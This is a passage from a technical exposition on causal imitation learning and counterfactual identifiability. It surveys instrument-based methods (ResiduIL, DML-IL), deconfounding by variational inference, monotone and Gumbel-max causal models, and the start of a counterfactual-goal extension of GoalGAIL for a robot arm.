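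ResiduIL needs only the recordings. It trains the policy against a second network f, which sees the earlier state and tries to predict the policy's error:

min over π, max over f: E[2(aₜ − π(sₜ)) f(sₜ₋₁) − f(sₜ₋₁)²]

With a response of 2.5 in the example, the error is −0.5Z + 0.5U, and f can predict part of it from Z. With a response of 2, the error is U, which f cannot predict from Z.

Swamy and colleagues tested both algorithms on a simulated lunar lander and two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant. They trained the experts by reinforcement learning and added the noise themselves. Both algorithms came closer to the expert's intended actions than cloning did, and on the two robots they nearly matched the expert's performance given enough data.

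Comparing the instrument-based policy with a cloned one also tests for hidden disturbances. Swamy and colleagues proved that, in any given state, the cloned action minus the instrument-based action equals the average disturbance. In the example, 2.5S − 2S = 0.5S, which is the average of U given S. Mapping these differences shows in which states the disturbance biases a clone most. In practice, a weak instrument or an undertrained network would also produce differences.

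### Disturbances that last longer

If a disturbance affects three actions instead of two, sₜ₋₁ already contains some of the noise in aₜ and is no longer a valid instrument. Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025) made this change to the benchmark in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, and the performance of DoubIL and ResiduIL dropped sharply. In their own model, a disturbance affects the current action and the next τ actions, so the most recent valid instrument is the state τ steps back.

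The learner does not know τ, so the method must find it from the data. For each candidate past state sₖ, it fits a function l(sₜ) so that the error aₜ − l(sₜ) averages zero for every value of sₖ. It then tests whether the error is fully independent of sₖ, which is a stronger condition. If sₖ is a valid instrument, l is the expert's policy and the error is only noise, so the test succeeds.

The check can fail to catch an invalid instrument if all the noise is Gaussian. Suppose we mistakenly use W = Z + U/2 in the earlier example. The estimated response is 3.5 / 1.5, or about 2.33, and the error is −Z/3 + 2U/3. This error is uncorrelated with W, which for Gaussian variables in a linear model means it is also independent of W, so the check accepts W. If Z and U were instead fair coins worth +1 or −1, the error would still be uncorrelated with W, but W would determine it exactly, so the check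 could detect the problem. Zeng and colleagues proved that in linear models with some non-Gaussian noise, the check accepts valid instruments and rejects invalid ones, given unlimited data. For nonlinear models, they need a more technical condition on how the error and the candidate vary together.

The full method has two stages:

1. Test sₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₂ and so on in turn, and keep the first one that passes.
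2. Train the policy with that instrument, using a version of DoubIL that simulates several steps or a version of ResiduIL that needs no simulator.

They ran it on the same three tasks, with disturbances that lasted three to seven steps and followed seven different distributions. They used 10 to 50 expert trajectories. With enough trajectories, the first stage picked a valid instrument more than 80% of the time under every distribution, and about 90% of the time on the two robots. With few, an independence test easily misses a real dependence, so the search would tend to stop too soon, at a state the disturbance has already affected.

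The resulting policies outperformed cloning, DoubIL and ResiduIL on all three tasks, especially with few demonstrations. They also did better when Zeng and colleagues removed the confounding, which left no bias for an instrument to correct. Some of the advantage therefore probably has another source, so the policy results are weaker evidence for the method than the instrument-finding results are. Zeng and colleagues expect performance to suffer if the pattern of confounding itself changes over time.

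### What the expert sees and what nobody sees

An airline's pricing staff know about holidays and local events that aren't in the sales data. The final price also depends on fluctuating operating costs, which the staff don't know when they set their profit margin. A learner should try to infer what the staff knew about demand and respond to it as they did, but it should not imitate the effect of the costs.

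Shao and colleagues built this distinction into a single model:

aₜ = π(sₜ, oₜ) + eₜ

Here oₜ is what the expert sees and the learner doesn't, and eₜ is noise that neither of them sees. Both may change over time and affect later states. The noise has a horizon k, meaning its values k steps apart are independent.

In the doctoral thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) shows how earlier problems fit this model. Swamy and colleagues' setting has noise but no hidden context that only the expert sees, while other work has such context but no noise. De Haan and colleagues' dashboard-light example fits if we treat the road hazard as the hidden noise, though in the original problem the hazard is visible in the camera image.

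The learner's policy takes the whole history hₜ of states and actions as its input, and aims for the best guess of the expert's intended action given that history. Cloning from the history misses this target because recent states and actions also carry information about eₜ. The history up to k steps ago carries none, so it can serve as the instrument. The policy has to satisfy

E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0,

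which says that the old history must not help predict the policy's average error. Their algorithm, DML-IL, first learns a model that generates the last k steps from the older history, then trains the policy on the generated steps.

Shao and colleagues bound the shortfall in total reward by T²(cεν + 2δ), where T is the number of steps, ε is the training error, ν measures how weak the instrument is, c depends on the noise distribution, and δ measures how much of oₜ cannot be inferred from the history. They prove that ν never decreases as k grows.

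The experts were a hand-written pricing policy and networks trained to control three simulated robots, with 40 trajectories of 500 steps for each task. The robots had to run at a target speed that changed during the episode and that only the expert could see. DML-IL did best on all four tasks. ResiduIL removed much of the noise but had to assume an average target speed. Cloning did badly even with the history as input, so the history was of little use unless the method also dealt with the noise. When the noise lasted 20 steps in the pricing task, DML-IL was hardly better than ResiduIL, because a history that ends 20 steps ago contains little information about current demand.

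In the robot tasks, the researchers divided the robot's recorded movements by the hidden target speed so that the learner could infer the speed from past positions. Real recordings may not contain such a clue.

The user has to supply k. An overestimate is safe in principle but weakens the instrument, while an underestimate makes it invalid. The 2026 version of Shao and colleagues' paper reports results for a true horizon of 10 when the user enters a smaller k. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert without noise gets 1.

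| Horizon entered | HalfCheetah | Ticket pricing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Performance on HalfCheetah holds up under a fairly large error and then collapses, while performance on ticket pricing declines steadily. Shao and colleagues say that k generally can't be verified from the data, though indirect tests can cast doubt on a particular choice of k. Zeng and colleagues' result doesn't contradict this, since their test can verify an instrument only under assumptions about the noise and the equations, and the data don't establish those assumptions either.

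### Inferring a hidden context from the episode

A disturbance that lasts the whole episode affects every past state, so past states can't serve as instruments against it. But if a hidden circumstance never changes, the learner has another chance to identify it at each step. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, describe drivers who slow down after hearing a forecast of ice, even where the ice is invisible. A self-driving car without the forecast could learn about the ice from how its wheels grip.

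Cloning the expert with a network that takes the episode so far as input fails because the network uses its own speed as evidence about the road. In the demonstrations, drivers who know about ice go slowly, so fast driving indicates that there is no ice. When the network is driving fast, it therefore acts as if the road is clear, even though its speed isn't based on knowledge of the ice.

Vuorio and colleagues illustrate the mistake with a row of five levers. One, chosen at random, pays out three times in four, and the others pay out one time in four. The expert knows which lever is best and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The learner doesn't know, so it picks lever 1 at random, and the lever doesn't pay out.

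A learner trained on demonstrations reasons as if the expert had made that pull. The expert is six times as likely to pull lever 1 if it is the good one, while a failure is only a third as likely. Together these double the odds on lever 1. The correct calculation ignores the choice of lever, because the learner made it without knowing anything, and uses only the failure, which divides the odds by three. Repeating both calculations gives the following beliefs that lever 1 is the good one:

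| Failures in a row on lever 1 | Treating own pulls as evidence | Using only the outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 67% | 0.9% |

The naive learner grows more confident with every failure and keeps pulling the same lever because it treats its own past actions as evidence about the hidden context. Those actions are interventions, do(a), which carry no information about the causes that would normally have produced them. The harm depends on where most of the evidence comes from. The mistake does the most harm when the expert is consistent and the environment is noisy, and almost none when the environment quickly reveals the context.

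Vuorio and colleagues correct the mistake as follows:

1. The learner acts in the environment without knowing the context. A network learns to infer the context from how the environment responds. The learner's actions can't depend on a context it doesn't know, so the network has no reason to treat them as evidence.
2. The same network infers the context of each expert demonstration.
3. The learner clones the expert, with the state and the inferred context as inputs.
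4. When the learner acts on its own, it updates its inference after each step and does what the expert would do in the context it currently infers.

This requires access to the environment but no further answers from the expert. Vuorio and colleagues also prove that demonstrations alone could be enough, given infinitely many of them, each infinitely long and covering every combination of state and action infinitely often, conditions that no real set of demonstrations comes close to meeting.

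On the levers, the corrected learner matched the ideal solution, while a network with memory trained by cloning did much worse than the expert. Three further tasks used a lunar lander whose left and right engine controls might be swapped, a HalfCheetah with a hidden target speed and an Ant with a hidden destination. The corrected learner clearly beat cloning on all three. It matched DAgger, which can query the expert during training, on two of them and came close on the third. GAIL did worse than cloning on HalfCheetah and Ant.

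These are favourable conditions, because trained networks supplied unlimited demonstrations and the researchers added noise to bring out the problem. In a version of HalfCheetah without that noise, ordinary cloning did as well as DAgger.

The argument about levers also applies to Shao and colleagues' policy. The policy infers what the expert knew from a history that includes past actions, and it learns to do this from the expert's demonstrations. When it acts alone, it may treat its own past actions as if the expert had chosen them. Their bound doesn't rule this out, because δ measures how revealing the expert's histories are, not the learner's.

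Someone modelling a recorded expert, on the other hand, should use the expert's actions as evidence, because the expert knew the context. Abduction infers u from the expert's choice. The restriction applies only to actions that the learner chose.

The context must also affect something the learner can observe. A learner can detect ice from how the car handles, but it can't detect a driver's private destination that way. The Ant could look for its hidden destination only because its sensors gave a noisy reading of the direction and distance to it. Without such a reading, someone has to tell the learner where to go.

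### Choosing between manoeuvres

All the instrument results above are for continuous actions (a thrust, a set of joint torques or a price). Vuorio and colleagues' levers and engine controls are discrete choices, which their method handles without change because it works with the probability of each action. None of the four groups tested a human expert.

The instrument methods assume that noise adds to the intended action. That makes sense for wind and steering, but a driver can't overtake plus 0.3. Consider four equally common situations on a road, where Z is whether a lorry set off late, by chance:

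| Driver | Lorry late (Z)? | Driver ends up behind it (S)? | Driver overtakes (A)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | no | yes | yes |
| Hurried | yes | yes | yes |
| Calm | no | no | no |
| Calm | yes | yes | no |

If we put every driver behind a lorry, half would overtake, and with no lorry ahead none would, so the true effect is 0.5. A simple comparison of the recordings gives 0.67, because two of the three situations with a lorry ahead end in overtaking. Z meets all three conditions for an instrument, but the share of drivers who overtake is one half whether or not the lorry was late, so the instrument-based estimate is 0, which is further from the true effect than the simple comparison.

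The estimate fails because the lateness of the lorry changes the situation only for calm drivers, who never overtake. This wouldn't matter if the noise were additive, because everyone would then respond to the state by the same amount. But the noise in a yes-or-no choice usually can't be additive. Here, a hurried driver behind a lorry is 0.5 above the average and a calm one 0.5 below it, while on an empty road both are at the average, so the size of the "noise" depends on the state.

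Shao and colleagues suggest handling discrete actions by treating the policy's output as scores for the options. This produces a valid action but doesn't make the noise additive. Like Swamy and colleagues, they note that without additive noise, the data generally give only upper and lower bounds on the expert's response.

To get a single answer for manoeuvres, we would need a more specific model of the choice. For example, we could assume that each manoeuvre's score is a function of the state plus noise, that the expert picks the manoeuvre with the highest score, and that the noise has a known distribution. We would also need a model of how the same noise affects the state, to tell hurried drivers from calm ones who happened to be behind a lorry.

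High-level decisions are also few and far apart, which makes past states weaker instruments than they are in motor control. If an operator performs four subtasks in a kitchen and a hidden influence has a horizon of three decisions, only the fourth decision has a valid past state, and that state may be a poor predictor of the operator's current situation.

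## Fitting the decision mechanism so that counterfactuals are determined

Suppose we know what the expert's choice m depends on and have dealt with any hidden causes, so that the noise u is independent of the state s and the goal g. We still need to learn the equation m = f(s, g, u). Most methods adjust f until the choices it produces from random noise have the same distribution as the expert's in each situation. Even a perfect match may not determine what the expert would have done with a different goal.

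There are several ways to write and fit the equation:

- **Additive noise.** The equation is m = h(s, g) + u. We train h by ordinary regression, and whatever it fails to predict is u.
- **Variational autoencoder.** One network, the encoder, takes a recorded choice and its circumstances and gives a probability distribution over u. Another, the decoder, rebuilds the choice from u, s and g. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the encoder for straying from a fixed noise distribution. Jabri and colleagues' subgoal model uses a double autoencoder.
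- **Normalizing flow.** A chain of invertible steps turns Gaussian noise into a choice, with s and g setting the parameters of each step. Training maximises the probability density of the recorded choices. Running the chain backwards gives the u behind any recorded choice.
- **Discrete-choice model.** For a choice from a list, the option with the highest noisy score wins, as in the earlier suggestion for manoeuvres. Training adjusts the scores until the model picks each option as often as the expert did.

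In *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs*, Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023) warn that researchers have used neural networks of this kind to answer counterfactual questions without asking whether the data determine the answers.

### Two models that fit equally well

The expert on a line stood at s = 2 with goal g = 10 and chose m = 7. Under the model m = (g − s) + u, the noise was −1, and with goal 5 the expert would have chosen 2. Now consider a different model:

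m = (g − s) + sign(g − 7)u,

where the sign is +1 if g is 7 or more and −1 otherwise. The recorded goal was 10, so abduction again gives u = −1. But with goal 5 the sign flips, and the prediction is (5 − 2) + 1 = 4.

If u is distributed symmetrically around zero, −u has the same distribution, so the two models predict the same distribution of choices for every state and goal. Collecting more recordings cannot distinguish them, and neither can an experiment that gives many experts goal 5.

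But the models describe different people, both of them believable. Under the steady model, which gives the answer 2, u = −1 could mean that the expert felt cautious and would have aimed short whatever the goal. Under the flipping model, which gives 4, it could mean that the expert wasn't concentrating and drifted towards a habitual step length, which makes far targets too short and near ones too long.

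The trick also works without symmetric noise. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman give an example with a cause T that is 0 or 1 and noise U spread evenly between 0 and 1. In both of their models, Y = U when T = 1. When T = 0, the first model has Y = U − 1 and the second has Y = −U, so Y is spread evenly between −1 and 0 in both. Suppose we record Y = −0.2 with T = 0. Had T been 1, Y would have been 0.8 under the first model and 0.2 under the second. For any continuous choice, we can build a second model like this by reversing the ranking of the noise in some situations, so that the highest value has the effect of the lowest.

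### When the choice is a single number

Monotonicity rules this reversal out. Suppose the choice and the noise u are each a single number, u is independent of the causes, and f is smooth and either strictly increasing in u in every situation or strictly decreasing in u in every situation. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that all such models that fit the data give the same counterfactuals, provided the choices have a smooth distribution without gaps. They credit the result to Lu and colleagues, who had proved it differently.

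The proof works because a monotone mechanism preserves ranks. Suppose the noise in the example is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The choice of 7 is one standard deviation below the average of 8, so it is at the 16th percentile. With goal 5, the average is 3 and the expert would still be at the 16th percentile, so the choice would be 2. The flipping model instead moves the expert to the 84th percentile.

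Additive noise is a special case. *CAFE* (2026), which presents a method for predicting counterfactuals, proves that additive models fitting the same data differ only by constants, which cancel in the counterfactual prediction. For example, if we add 3 to the predictable part of the steady model and subtract 3 from the noise, abduction gives u = −4, and the prediction for goal 5 is still 3 + 3 − 4 = 2.

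Monotonicity is a weaker assumption than additivity because it lets the amount of noise vary with the situation. Suppose experts err in proportion to their distance from the goal, so that m = (g − s)(1 + u). The recorded choice then gives u = −1/8, and with goal 5 the expert would have chosen 3 × 7/8, or about 2.6. Proportional noise can be distinguished from additive noise in the recordings, since choices would vary less for near goals. The theorem still has to assume that an expert who aims short at a far goal would also aim short at a near one, because this can't be checked from the recordings.

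### One-to-one mechanisms and hidden causes

Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023), in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, study a wider class of mechanisms, called bijective, in which each possible choice in a given situation comes from exactly one value of the noise. They prove that two such mechanisms give the same counterfactuals if and only if relabelling the noise in the same way in every situation turns one into the other.

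They then give three settings in which the data determine the mechanism up to a relabelling. One is the monotone case with independent noise. In another, a hidden cause affects both the situation and the choice, but an instrument is available. The mechanism must still be monotone in a single noise variable, and the instrument must affect the situation strongly and take at least as many values as the situation does. This removes the assumption of additive noise that Swamy and colleagues needed. It doesn't cover the drivers behind a lorry, however, because the theorem requires a smooth mechanism and overtaking is a yes-or-no choice.

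In the last setting, a recorded variable Z accounts for all the dependence between the noise and the situation. The noise can have several dimensions if its distribution varies enough with Z. For d dimensions, the proof requires d + 1 suitably different values of Z.

The model is fitted by drawing noise in a way that guarantees the required independence, then training a flow to reproduce the data. It was tested on a video-streaming simulator that supplied the true counterfactuals. The model had to predict how fast a piece of video would have downloaded at a different picture quality, given the network's hidden capacity. Its squared error was 4.1% of a standard simulator's when the training data included randomly chosen qualities, 10.0% with an instrument and 10.4% with a variable Z.

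Monotonicity has a physical basis in this example because a faster link speeds up the download at any picture quality. A similar basis is harder to find for a person's choices.

### When the choice has several coordinates

A subgoal is often a position, described by two or three numbers. Suppose an expert picks points on a table, and the points scatter around each target in a round Gaussian cloud. In one recorded case, the expert picked a point 1 cm to the left of the target. If the target had been on the other side of the table, the expert might again have picked a point 1 cm to its left. But a model that rotates the noise by 90 degrees for targets on that side would put the point in a different direction from the target. Both models fit the data equally well, because a round cloud looks the same after a rotation.

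Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman generalize this into an impossibility result. Any continuous noise with several dimensions can be rewritten as a rotationally symmetric Gaussian. Rotating this noise in some situations but not others changes the counterfactuals without changing the distribution of choices, unless rotations don't affect the mechanism's output, in which case the noise didn't need several dimensions. The result holds even with unlimited data and no hidden confounders.

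Rotations alone would allow the expert's counterfactual choice to lie anywhere on a circle around the new target. *Symmetries of Counterfactuals* (Braun, Daoud and Peña, 2026) shows that if we allow every smooth, invertible mechanism, and nothing in the records carries information about the noise, the choice could be any point in the plane.

To get a single answer, we need to restrict the form of the mechanism. Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, work out how much has to be fixed. They call two models exogenously isomorphic if both allow the same ordering of causes before effects and each noise variable uᵢ has a one-to-one relabelling hᵢ with these properties:

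- It turns the noise distribution of one model into that of the other.
- It makes the equations agree, so that f′ᵢ(v, hᵢ(uᵢ)) = fᵢ(v, uᵢ) for every setting v of the recorded variables.

The relabelling must not depend on v. For example, measuring u in inches instead of centimetres is a valid relabelling. The steady and flipping models are not isomorphic, because turning one into the other would require keeping u unchanged for far goals and changing its sign for near ones. Chen and Du prove that isomorphic models agree on every counterfactual question, so the exact scale of u doesn't matter.

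They also identify a class, triangular monotonic models, in which every model that fits is isomorphic to every other. The coordinates in these models have a fixed order. The first depends on one noise number, the second on that number and another, and so on, and each coordinate always rises or always falls with its own noise number. The result also requires a known causal order, independent noise for the different variables, and data that cover all values.

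In tests on 50 random synthetic models, one of Chen and Du's neural versions had an average counterfactual error of 0.46. The error rose to 0.79 when they reversed the causal order, 0.67 when they dropped the triangular form and 0.53 when the noise variables were not independent.

For positions on the table, a triangular model might have the expert choose the left-right position first and the depth second. The reverse order, fitted to the same data, can give a different counterfactual, so the order is an assumption about the expert that needs to be justified.

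### Mechanisms that change direction

The same small push can turn a box clockwise or anticlockwise depending on where the robot touches it, so a mechanism that is always increasing would be wrong. Tan, Chen and Du (2026) extend the theory to such cases in *Counterfactual Identifiability Beyond Global Monotonicity*. They require that the mechanism be invertible in each situation, and that the relabelling between any two fitting models be the same in every situation. They prove that these two conditions together are equivalent to exogenous isomorphism. They also show that invertibility alone isn't enough, using the pair Y = sign(X)U and Y = U, which has the same form as the two subgoal models.

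We can't check the condition on relabelling by examining only the model we have fitted, because the condition compares pairs of models. For a continuous choice, reversing the ranking of the noise in some situations always produces a rival model that violates it. The condition can therefore hold only if we already know enough to exclude those rivals. If we know that the expert's response flips at 7, the answer is 4, and if we know that it never flips, the answer is 2. The theorem specifies what we need to know, but we have to learn it from another source.

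Tan and colleagues propose CausalInverter, a model that multiplies a monotone function of the noise by a learned gate that is +1 or −1 depending on the situation. They compared it with other models on 108 synthetic problems. The table gives the mean squared error of the counterfactuals.

| True mechanism | Additive noise | Monotone triangular | Bijective flow | CausalInverter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
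| Never flips | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| Flips at a threshold | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.730 | 0.161 |
| Flips gradually | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.594 | 0.096 |

The gate found the right direction about 97% of the time. Some of these problems used Gaussian noise, for which even a perfect fit can't determine the direction, so part of the gate's accuracy probably comes from assumptions built into the model.

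They then simulated a robot opening a door and another pushing a box to a goal. For each task, they asked 32 counterfactual questions about whether the robot would have succeeded if it had acted differently.

| Model | Door: correct on success | Door: squared error | Push: correct on success | Push: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.88 | 0.228 | 0.75 | 0.0017 |
| Simple neural network | 1.00 | 0.137 | 0.75 | 0.0071 |
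| Transformer | 1.00 | 0.192 | 0.66 | 0.0021 |
| Conditional flow | 0.84 | 0.060 | 0.66 | 0.0030 |
| CausalInverter | 1.00 | 0.108 | 0.56 | 0.0027 |

When Tan and colleagues repeated the Door test with three random seeds, CausalInverter was right about success 96% of the time, compared with 71% for the conditional flow and 55% for the Transformer. They did not retest the simple neural network, which had also scored 1.00 in the original test.

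On Push, simpler models did better, scoring 0.75 against CausalInverter's 0.56. Tan and colleagues explain that the direction of the response changes much less often in this task, so the extra structure restricts the model without helping it. A model that always predicted failure would also score 0.75, because the robot would have failed in 24 of the 32 cases. Both tasks test how well a model predicts objects' responses to a robot, not how an expert chooses.

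### Recording something related to the noise

Extra information about the expert can help determine which model is right when the choices alone are not enough. Suppose operators rate how tired they are, and tiredness is related to u but affects the choice of subgoal only through u. Starting from position 2 with goal 10, tired operators choose 7 on average. The steady model then predicts that tired operators with goal 5 will choose 2 on average, and the flipping model predicts 4. We can check these predictions against the recordings. An auxiliary label on each record can be used in the same way.

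Braun and colleagues work out how much such a variable helps. For each value of the variable, the true counterfactual map must turn the distribution of outcomes under one treatment into the distribution under another. The more these distributions differ, the fewer wrong maps can meet this requirement. In a synthetic example with two-dimensional outcomes, the possible answers covered the whole plane when the variable had one value, but shrank to two points when it had two values and to a single point when it had four.

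This also lets us test the fitted model. We use the model to infer the noise behind each record, then check whether that noise is independent of the treatment among people with the same value of the extra variable. If the noise isn't independent, either the model is wrong or the extra variable affects the outcome directly. Without such a variable, we can't use the data to test the assumed form.

Braun and colleagues tried the test on a clinical trial that randomly assigned adults with HIV to one drug (532 patients) or a combination of two (522 patients). The outcomes were counts of two kinds of immune cell after 20 weeks, and the extra variable was the same counts before treatment. The test overwhelmingly rejected a deliberately wrong model that reflected the noise for one group. It did not reject triangular models with either ordering of the cell types, or a model based on optimal transport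 (which turns one distribution into another with as little overall movement as possible). The triangular and transport predictions typically differed by 0.15 standard deviations, which was too small for the test to detect.

### Choices from a list

Suppose that an expert driver overtakes with probability 0.7 in clear weather and 0.3 in rain, and that the weather is independent of the noise in the driver's decision. We see the driver overtake in clear weather. Would they have overtaken on that occasion if it had been raining?

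On any occasion, the driver would overtake in both kinds of weather, in only one, or in neither. The records determine the rate of overtaking in each kind of weather, 0.7 and 0.3, but not how often the driver would overtake in both.

| What the driver would do on an occasion | Least overlap | Independent | Most overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake in both kinds of weather | 0 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Overtake only in clear weather | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
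| Overtake only in rain | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Overtake in neither | 0 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Chance of overtaking in rain, given overtaking in clear weather | 0 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

The last row is the first row divided by 0.7, so the answer can be anything from 0 to 0.43. Every value in that range fits the data perfectly.

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, propose a model that gives a single answer. The expert picks the option j with the highest value of

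log P(j | circumstances) + Uⱼ,

where each Uⱼ is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. With noise of this shape, the model picks each option with exactly the probability P(j), so it can reproduce any set of choice probabilities. To answer a counterfactual question, we draw many sets of noise values that are consistent with the recorded choice, change the probabilities to those for the new circumstances, and see which option comes out on top each time.

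With two options, only the difference between their noise values matters. The driver overtakes in clear weather if the difference in favour of overtaking is above −0.85, and in rain if it is above +0.85. Any difference above +0.85 is also above −0.85, so no driver overtakes only in rain. This is the column with the most overlap, where the answer is 0.3/0.7, or 0.43.

The justification is a principle that Oberst and Sontag call counterfactual stability. If the expert chose option i, a change of circumstances should not make them switch to option j unless it raised the probability of j relative to i. Rain makes overtaking less likely relative to staying behind, so it shouldn't cause anyone to start overtaking. With two options, stability implies monotonicity and so determines the answer. Oberst and Sontag say that such assumptions can't be tested with data, and they appeal to causal intuition,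 which could be wrong here. Some drivers might overtake in rain to escape the spray from a lorry. If this happened on 0.05 of occasions, the driver would overtake in both kinds of weather on 0.25 of them, and the answer would be 0.36.

Their example with four options shows what stability rules out, if we think of the options as routes. The expert takes routes A to D with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20, and roadworks would change these to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. On the recorded occasion the expert took B. One model that fits these probabilities predicts that roadworks would have made the expert switch to C, and another predicts a switch to D. Stability excludes the switch to C, which is strange because the roadworks make C less likely and leave B as likely as before.

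With more than two options, however, stability alone doesn't determine the counterfactual. In the example, the Gumbel-max model predicts that the expert would have stayed with B 77% of the time and switched to D 23%. A model in which the expert would always have stayed with B also satisfies stability and fits the same probabilities. The 77% comes from the shape and independence of the Gumbel noise.

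Oberst and Sontag designed the model to simulate how patients respond to treatment. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2022), in *Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions*, applied it to human judgements. Their version uses one person's label for an image to predict what another person would have said. It allows people who judge alike to share the same noise. On 20,426 labels for 1,560 images, their model was more accurate than a version without the causal model.

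We can check these counterfactuals against the data because the people judged separately. If asking one person doesn't affect another's answer, then the second person's label on an image both labeled is what they would have said if asked instead of the first. We can't check a change of goal this way, because a person who has already made a decision can't make it afresh under a different goal.

### Estimating the worst-case disagreement

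It is often hard to prove that a particular set of assumptions determines the counterfactuals. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman suggest searching for a model that fits equally well and disagrees as much as possible:

1. Train a model on the data in the usual way, with all the assumptions built in.
2. Choose a set of counterfactual questions. They pair recorded cases with alternative circumstances drawn at random from the data.
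3. Choose a target level of disagreement, and train another model under the same assumptions to minimise L + (D − target)². Here L measures how badly the new model fits the data, and D measures how far its counterfactual answers are from the original model's.
4. Repeat step 3 with higher targets, and plot the fit against the disagreement reached.
5. Take the largest disagreement that doesn't worsen the fit as the estimate of the worst-case error.

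They first tried simply rewarding disagreement, but it could grow without limit and made training unstable, which is why they use a target.

They tested the procedure on a monotone mechanism that links the thickness of a handwritten digit to its brightness. The fit began to worsen as soon as they asked for any disagreement, as it should when the data determine the counterfactuals. They also tested a mechanism with two-dimensional noise, where the fit stayed good until the disagreement reached about 1. On their scale, a disagreement of 1 equals the average squared difference between a recorded value and its true counterfactual, so the possible error was as large as the change they were trying to predict.

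*Computational Identifiability* (2026) describes a related approach of searching the models that fit the data for the highest and lowest answers to one question. If the two are equal, the data determine the answer. In the overtaking example, a successful search would return 0 and 0.43.

A small disagreement between the two networks is reassuring only if the assumptions built into them are true. If both networks must be monotone, the procedure will return 2 even for an expert whose response flips. The search can also miss a rival network because training went badly, so the estimated disagreement may be too low.

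### Which assumptions suit human choices

A learner that only has to make the average choice for a new goal doesn't need an individual counterfactual, because it would choose 3 under both the steady and flipping models. The assumptions matter when we want to know what a particular expert would have done on a particular occasion, or to generate demonstrations that preserve each expert's habits.

For a choice that is a single number, monotone noise is a sensible default, and it is safer than additive noise because people's choices often vary more in some situations than in others. It is appropriate when whatever made a person choose a high value in one situation would also have made them choose a high value in another. A cautious driver probably meets this condition by leaving a longer gap at every speed. But a doctor who is reluctant to depart from the standard dose will give too much to patients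 who need little and too little to those who need a lot, which violates the condition in the same way as the flipping model.

It helps to describe a position in coordinates that mean something to the person, such as how far short of the target it is and how far to the side. These are more likely to reflect stable habits than distances along the edges of a table. If there is no good reason to put either coordinate first, we can fit the model with both orders and see how much the answers differ.

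For a choice from a list, we should report the range as well as the Gumbel-max answer. The Gumbel-max model is most believable when a change in circumstances makes an option less attractive to everyone, and less believable when people respond in opposite ways, as when one driver slows down in rain and another hurries to get home. Independent noise is also a poor assumption when options are similar. If two of the four routes use the motorway, a driver who wants to avoid motorways today will avoid both, so it would be better to model the choice of road type first and then the route.

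Where possible, the best remedy is to collect data that bear on the assumption, for example by having the same operator make several choices in quick succession with different goals. If operators who aim short at far goals also aim short at near ones a minute later, that supports the steady model. If they aim long at near ones, that supports the flipping model. This works only if the reason for aiming short lasts from one choice to the next, and if making one choice doesn't change how the operator makes another.

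## A complete method: counterfactual goals for a robot arm

Jabri and colleagues built a causal model of an expert's choices from demonstrations and used it to train a learner. They wanted a simulated robot arm to learn from about ten demonstrations, so they used the model to generate extra examples with goals the expert never pursued. These examples train the discriminator, so they affect the learner mainly through its reward. Using counterfactuals this way is much less demanding than working out what a particular expert would have done, and some errors that would invalidate that answer do little harm here.

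### GoalGAIL, the starting point

The method extends GoalGAIL, the combination of GAIL and hindsight relabelling that Ding and colleagues introduced in 2019. The policy and the discriminator both receive the goal g alongside the state s. Training repeats these steps:

1. Pick a goal at random, let the learner try to reach it, and store the attempt.
2. Draw a batch of steps from the stored attempts and another from the demonstrations.
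3. Relabel most of the learner's steps, replacing the goal with a state that the same attempt reached later. Do the same to the expert's steps.
4. Train the discriminator D to give high values to the expert's steps and low values to the learner's.
5. Reward the learner with a weighted sum of log D(s, g, a) and a bonus for reaching the goal, and improve the policy with DDPG, a reinforcement learning algorithm that can reuse old attempts.

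Relabelling the demonstrations already involves a counterfactual claim. Ding and colleagues reason that if the expert had been aiming for a state it passed along the way, it would have made the same moves. This is plausible if the expert always takes the quickest path, because every part of a quickest path is also a quickest path. But it fails when stopping at a place differs from passing through it. For example, a puck that a robot hits to a stop a metre away passes the half-metre mark, but an expert aiming for that mark would have hit it more gently.

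Ding and colleagues tested GoalGAIL on four simulated tasks with 20 demonstrations each. It learned faster than hindsight relabelling without demonstrations, which reached the same final performance with enough training. GAIL without hindsight learned quickly at first and then stopped improving. They explain that its reward doesn't indicate whether the learner reached the goal, so once it has learned all it can from the demonstrations, it can't extend its skill to goals far from them.

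### The motivator and its two autoencoders

Jabri and colleagues insert a latent variable m, the motivator, between the expert's circumstances and its action:

m = f(s, g, u)

They describe m as an intermediate goal on the way to g, defined relative to the current state. The learner's policy then takes m as input instead of the s and g that an ordinary goal-conditioned policy would take.

The recordings contain neither m nor u, so the method infers both using two variational autoencoders. Each autoencoder compresses its input into a code and then reconstructs the input from that code.

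| Autoencoder | The encoder receives | Code | The decoder has to rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | s, g, a | u | s, g, a |
| Motivator | s, g, u | m | s, g, u |

Each encoder outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution over its code. The loss for the noise autoencoder is

‖d(u) − (s, g, a)‖² + KL(q(u | s, g, a) ‖ N(0, 1)),

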